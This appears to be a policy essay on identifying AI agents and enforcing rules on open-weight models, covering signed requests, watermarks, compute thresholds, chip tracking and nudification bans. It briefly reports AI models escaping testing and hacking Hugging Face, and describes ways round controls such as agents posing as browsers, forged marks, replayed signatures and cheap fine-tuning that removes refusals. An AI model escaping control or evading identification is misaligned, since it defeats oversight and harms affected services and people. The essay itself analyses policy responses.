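Identifying an AI agent takes more than its model's name, because two agents that run the same weights have the same digital fingerprint (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, such as a single chat session, much as an aircraft has its own identity as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information about it.

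*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds an "agent card" with further details, and suggests linking each action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how, after an incident, investigators could use the identifier to work out what happened, and a service could restrict the harmful agent without blocking every agent that uses the same model.

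The deploying company would attach the identifier, so the scheme works only if that company cooperates. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately is in effect their own deployer and can leave the identifier out, just as a hobbyist can build a drone without Remote ID.

Existing agents are far from meeting this proposal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025.

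| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default way of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Present themselves to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Support watermarks on the media they generate | 3 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |

The researchers read documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation says. The six that resemble ordinary browsers are a clearer problem. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because its browser agent Comet did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so may ignore websites' instructions to automated visitors. Ordinary browsers don't give their users' names either, but an agent can visit thousands of shops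 at once, which a human assistant can't do.

### Signed web requests

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method that any agent could use. The company running the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website then fetches the public key and checks the signature.

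A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

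The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had planned to submit an authentication method for approval by 30 April 2026, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The method is still a draft, and the current version dates from September.

The American standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One aim is to make an agent's actions traceable to the human who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and the next steps were still a topic for a November conference talk, according to the programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

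The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require every AI agent to identify itself. It has no separate category for agents, but its transparency rules cover those that interact with people or generate content, as Uuk explains. An agent that writes to a customer therefore has to disclose that it is AI, while one that only exchanges data with a website's server probably doesn't.

### Checking the customer

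A model or cloud provider can also ask for a name, a payment card or an identity document before it opens an account. Outsiders can't see this information, but the provider can use it to match harmful use to a customer, even if the customer later removes every mark from the output. The provider can then give the details to police if the law requires it. These checks also make bans more effective, because a banned user needs more than a new email address to return.

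DJI used a mild version of this before unlocking some of its zones. China's labelling rules contain another, which requires a provider that supplies content without a visible label to keep a record for at least six months. Investigators could in principle use that record and the identification number in the hidden label to trace a file to the provider and then to the user.

An identity check confirms who a customer is but doesn't show what they intend to do. Determined customers can borrow or steal an identity, and lawful customers who lack the right documents may lose access. There is no customer to check when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If they rent a computer instead, the cloud provider knows who is paying but may not know what the model is doing.

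### When the mark is missing

The first lesson from Remote ID is that a mark people can leave out mainly identifies those who comply. Wider use of the mark can even help those who don't comply. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 pictures online are AI-made, and 20 of those 400 are meant to deceive, and their makers always remove the mark.

| AI-made pictures with a mark | Unmarked pictures | AI-made share of the unmarked | Deceptions among the unmarked |
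|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 848 | 29% | 20 |
| 95% | 620 | 3% | 20 |

If 95% of AI-made pictures are marked, a viewer has good reason to assume that an unmarked picture is real, and would be right 97% of the time. But the unmarked pictures still include all 20 deceptions, which people are now more likely to believe. Marks could still be worthwhile because they would correctly label the other 380 AI-made pictures, some of which would have misled people by accident.

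Most web requests are unsigned, so Meunier and Major warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature. An unsigned request may come from a person, an older program or an agent that is hiding.

### Forged and borrowed marks

Unsigned AI marks, like Remote ID broadcasts without authentication, can be faked. An agent can identify itself to a website as a trusted agent, and a person can edit the record of a file's origin. A politician could label a real video as AI-made to escape blame, or an opponent could do so to discredit the video.

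Signatures solve much of this, though not all of it, and they are more practical here than on a drone because a web server has far more computing power than a drone's add-on module. In its basic form, the signature on a web request covers only the website and the agent's key address, so someone who obtains one signed request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a thief steals the secret key, the agent's operator can remove the matching public key, but each website will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy of the public key.

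A signature can also be genuine and misleading, because the operator of a harmful agent can sign every request correctly.

### Can anyone read the mark in time?

An invisible watermark can't be read without the right detector, just as police can't read Remote ID without a receiver. At the time of the 2025 audit, Google had released a detector for its watermark, but Meta had not. A platform that receives a picture from an unknown source might have to try every company's detector, and would miss any watermark whose detector it lacked. Shared technology would help, and Massin (2026) says in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google is working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others on transparency tools that include its SynthID watermark.

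Speed is less of a problem for content than it was for drones, because a platform can check a file automatically when someone uploads it. Finding the person responsible takes longer. The method agents use to sign their requests includes no registry that links the web address where an agent's keys are published to a person's name. Police would have to ask the company behind the address, and that company may be in another country. The user's details may also be gone by the time police ask for them. In China, a provider may already have deleted them if the investigation begins seven months after someone made an unlabelled video.

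### Admitting only what is identified

A service can make use of a missing mark by refusing everything without one. China does this with new drones, which can't fly until their owners have registered them. Similarly, a bank could accept payment instructions from an agent only if the agent is identified and linked to an account holder. A newspaper could refuse eyewitness photos that lack a valid signed record from the camera.

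*Infrastructure for AI Agents* explains that identifiers are easiest to require when a service deals only with agents or has a separate channel for them, because it can demand one before the service acts. This is harder for a public website because people use it too. If an unidentified agent looks like a person using a browser, the website can exclude it only by making people prove something about themselves as well. Chan considers identifiers most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. Requiring an identifier for reading a news article would affect far more people and prevent much less harm.

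The main drawback of identification is that it reduces anonymity. Someone using an agent to look up a disease or find a lawyer may want privacy, and a witness to police violence may need to publish a video without revealing which phone recorded it. Meunier and Major acknowledge this problem with signed requests and advise against tying a key to an individual. If the key belongs to a company instead, the website's operator can see which company's agent is visiting, but only the company can identify the user. Remote ID makes a similar compromise by keeping names out of the broadcast.

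Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let a website distinguish wanted agents from unwanted ones, and limit how many requests agents make, without connecting any request to a particular sender. This could protect a shop from an overload of automated visitors while keeping its customers' agents anonymous. But if one of those agents committed fraud, that anonymity would make its user much harder to find.

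## Where can rules on widely available AI still be enforced?

An AI identifier is useful only if some company or service can turn away people who don't have one. Most other AI rules also need a control point that users can't easily avoid. An open-weight model passes through several control points between the developer and a possible victim.

| Control point | Rule or action | Likely way round it | Who pays |
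|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | EU and state laws on the largest models | Staying below the line, or releasing from another country | Developers, and users who wait longer for a model |
| Hosting sites | Civitai's ban on models of real people | Moving to another site | The site, and people whose lawful models it removes |
| Cloud providers | A proposed American identity check | A false identity or a foreign provider | Providers and their customers |
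| Chips | Export controls, and a bill on location checks | Smuggling, or renting abroad | Chipmakers and buyers |
| App stores and payment firms | EU inquiries, and payment firms' own conditions | Websites and other ways to pay | Those firms, and lawful sellers they reject |
| Users | Criminal law | Anonymity | Police and courts |
| Targets | Fixing flaws, screening orders for DNA | Choosing a weaker target | Whoever runs the target |

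### Training and the decision to release

Until a model is released, a regulator has only one company to deal with. At this stage, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Developers who publish a model under a free licence are exempt from most of the Act's paperwork, but only below that threshold. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

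California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and makes no exception for open weights. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer must first publish a report about it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. The law doesn't require anyone to keep weights secret or to get permission before releasing them.

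New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue test and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An open-weight developer below the revenue threshold could avoid the heaviest duties even if its model were as capable as a large company's.

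SB 53 has already failed to cover a serious incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the incident either, because the models were still in testing. Lawfare makes the same criticism of rules that focus on deployment.

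A draft federal bill written by Anthropic goes further than disclosure by letting authorities block a model, but only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this limit would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). For an open-weight model, officials would have to predict the damage before release, using tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. They would also have little power over developers in China, where most popular open-weight models come from.

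### Where to draw the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes training after pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above 10²⁶, since the claim is only about "most" of them. California's 10²⁶ threshold may therefore cover the best models but miss others close behind them.

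Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI developers can fall below a compute threshold just by training more efficiently, whereas DJI probably had to design its Mini 4 Pro drone to stay under 250 grams.

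Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objects that Anthropic's bill, which uses that threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with start-ups and Sacks invests in them.

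A lower compute threshold would cover smaller companies. As a rough estimate, suppose a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $280 million. Training with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $28 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The lower computation threshold would also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, lowering the threshold tenfold keeps that ability above it for another 1 ÷ log₁₀(k) years.

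| Yearly fall in computation needed | Extra time from a tenfold lower line |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months |
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 5 times | 17 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |

A regulator could keep lowering the computing threshold, but each reduction would bring in more companies with fewer resources to comply. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy specialist Helen Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. A computing threshold can identify the companies training the largest models, but it is much worse at keeping a particular ability scarce, because later models reach the same ability with less computation.

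Thresholds also miss people who modify a finished model. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 processor-hours, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations under the same assumptions, which is one two-millionth of California's threshold. European guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

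One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss in pretraining. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability.

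### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 and said payment companies had required the change. Those companies succeeded where years of complaints had failed, because the site needed them to collect its users' money. But about 5,000 of the models then moved to Hugging Face. Even if all of them came from the 34,439 "Celebrity" versions that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, they made up only about one in seven of those versions. The ban may therefore have made such models noticeably harder to find, though it did not affect the 14.9 million earlier downloads.

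A hosting site can also delete models whose safeguards someone has removed. This could deter careless users and some opportunists, who rely on ordinary searches to find models, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy. Deleting a model also makes it harder for lawful users to get, since a site can't tell from the weights whether a security researcher or a criminal will download them.

Cloud companies can see more, at least about who is paying them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

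Such a check could work well for training, because few providers can supply millions of processor-hours and the bill alone would attract attention. It would work badly for fine-tuning, because a job that small looks like thousands of others. To find out what a customer was training, a provider would have to inspect private data, which would reduce the privacy of hospitals, law firms and everyone else who rents computers. Customers could also use a provider in a country without the rule.

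### Can a chip report where it is?

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical, expensive and made by only a few companies. The United States restricts their export to China, but smugglers evade the rules on a scale that is poorly known. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

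In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That would be about 62,500 processors, assuming a price of $40,000 each. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes what seem to be the same allegations, against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate he now believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

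The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. A House Rules Committee document, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular inspections, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server at a known location.

The last method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The server sends a message that only the right chip can answer and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip that passes this test with a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

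The chip location reporting proposed in the Chip Security Act is the closest thing in AI policy to a geofence, but it works more like Remote ID, because the chip would report its location and keep running wherever it was. A sentence of the bill quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but that wording doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. The Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, goes further than the quoted wording when it says the bill forbids kill switches.

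Location checks would make missing chips easier to notice than drones that evade Remote ID. When a drone doesn't broadcast, police may not know it exists, but the government could have a record of every exported chip and ask the owner why one had stopped responding. Someone would still have to investigate, and by then the chip could be in another country.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

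The choice of enforcement method may matter more than the technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's March version lets the Commerce Department accept "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but random visits would be harder to evade. The March version also gives the department up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

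The bill was not yet law in early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, by 42 votes to none according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If Congress passes the defence bill this month with the Chip Security Act in it, the one-year deadline would fall in December 2027. Chips already abroad could stay outside the system, as older drones did under the import ban.

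In May the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued a rule in November to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

Chipmakers would pay to develop location checks, and buyers would probably share the cost. Supporters argue that the checks could help sales, because American firms could supply Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

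Even perfect chip controls would mainly slow the training of new models. The 62,500 processors in the example would fill about 7,800 eight-chip servers, and just one of those servers, with the newest chips, can run Kimi K3. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but cannot stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

### The ban on nudification apps

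The EU bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a rare case of a government prohibiting a use of AI and then pressing the companies that distribute it. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Those measures can include detecting abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

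When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading. App stores are often the main way people reach the apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

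That afternoon, nine of the ten largest nudification websites were still online. They had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The figures come from research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament who want faster enforcement.

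One day is too short to test the ban, though the sites had more than four months' notice. The EU published the final text on 24 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, so an EU authority could easily act against it.

App stores and search engines could reduce the audience of the other nine even if the operators don't cooperate. That should work best on people who find a nudification app by chance or look for one on impulse. Someone who already knows a site's address doesn't need an app store, but may still need a way to pay. About five-sixths of the visits came from outside the EU, so even ending all visits from the EU would leave the operators with most of their traffic.

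The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to its prohibitions, so a free nudification app is as illegal as a paid one. It is less clear whether the ban covers an open-weight image generator released without an app, because the ban applies to AI "systems" and the weights are only one part of a system. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

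### Users and targets

The ban also prohibits using these systems, according to the legal text that Jarovsky quotes. But the Act's duties generally don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with someone who makes such images at home.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply whichever AI model the offender used. To prosecute, police still have to find the offender. The FBI found the operators of less than a third of unlawful drones at major events. Someone who makes a deepfake of a pupil may be easier to find if the image first spread among classmates, but a hacker in another country may be harder to find than any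 drone pilot.

The last control point is the target. Repairing a security flaw helps against any attacker, with or without AI, but the repair protects users only once it reaches them, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

Some misuse of AI can be controlled at a physical step. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA, and the supplier can check what they ordered. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, led to rules for screening these purchases. Screening doesn't depend on which AI model advised the buyer, but suppliers have to pay for it and honest laboratories may wait longer for their DNA.

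### Restrict release or prepare for it?

Toner accepts most of the argument for restricting dangerous models. AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, some people would try, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Defenders can't yet reliably prevent such attacks. Some conclude that governments must keep capable models away from attackers indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm will be too late to prevent the release.

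The record on drones partly supports this argument. A geofence cost almost nothing per drone, while the World Cup grants came to $357,000 for each drone seized, if their whole cost is attributed to the tournament. Acting before the product reached its users was much cheaper. But the geofence mostly stopped careless pilots, and supporters of restriction are worried about determined attackers. An AI restriction would have to keep every equally capable model away from those attackers, including models trained abroad.

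Toner objects that this gets harder every year. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

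*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It urges societies to work on adaptation too, which means reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. Toner calls the time between a frontier model's arrival and that of widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

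According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future*, this would look more like fraud prevention than arms control in practice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond quickly to anything unusual. Toner also suggests measures that need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure companies change their security practices.

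Prison nets, which work against any drone, are the best drone evidence for adaptation. But defenders can waste the time they have to prepare. Inspectors found some of the nets damaged, and the prison service underspent its security budgets while drone sightings were rising.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an open-weight model appears six months after a closed one with the same dangerous ability, and hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves.

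| What happens | Months when attackers have the ability and hospitals are unprepared |
|---|---|
| Hospitals start when the closed model appears | 12 |
| The same, with open release delayed by another 6 months | 6 |
| The same, with no delay but the work finished in 12 months | 6 |
| Open release delayed by 6 months, but hospitals start only then | 18 |

In this example, a delay helps as much as faster work, but only if the hospitals don't wait. A six-month buffer would be far too short for a government that moved as slowly as the United States did on Remote ID.

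Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, so she supports short delays before open release. Some supporters of restriction also want a delay of only a year or two, so the two sides disagree more sharply about indefinite controls. Toner's argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

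### What each approach costs

Restricting release harms lawful users the most. Safety researchers lose access to weights that some of their work requires, and farmers lose tools that work without a signal. Companies that depend on a few closed models have less power to negotiate prices. If only the United States restricts release, American developers lose business to Chinese ones, and attackers can still download Chinese models.

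Adaptation costs money every year, with no obvious point at which the spending could stop. If protecting a hospital cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, protecting the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would cost $3 billion a year. Some of that money would be well spent even if no open-weight model ever helped an attacker, because hospitals already face criminals who use other tools. But small hospitals and towns are the least able to pay, and attackers can look for those that have fallen behind.
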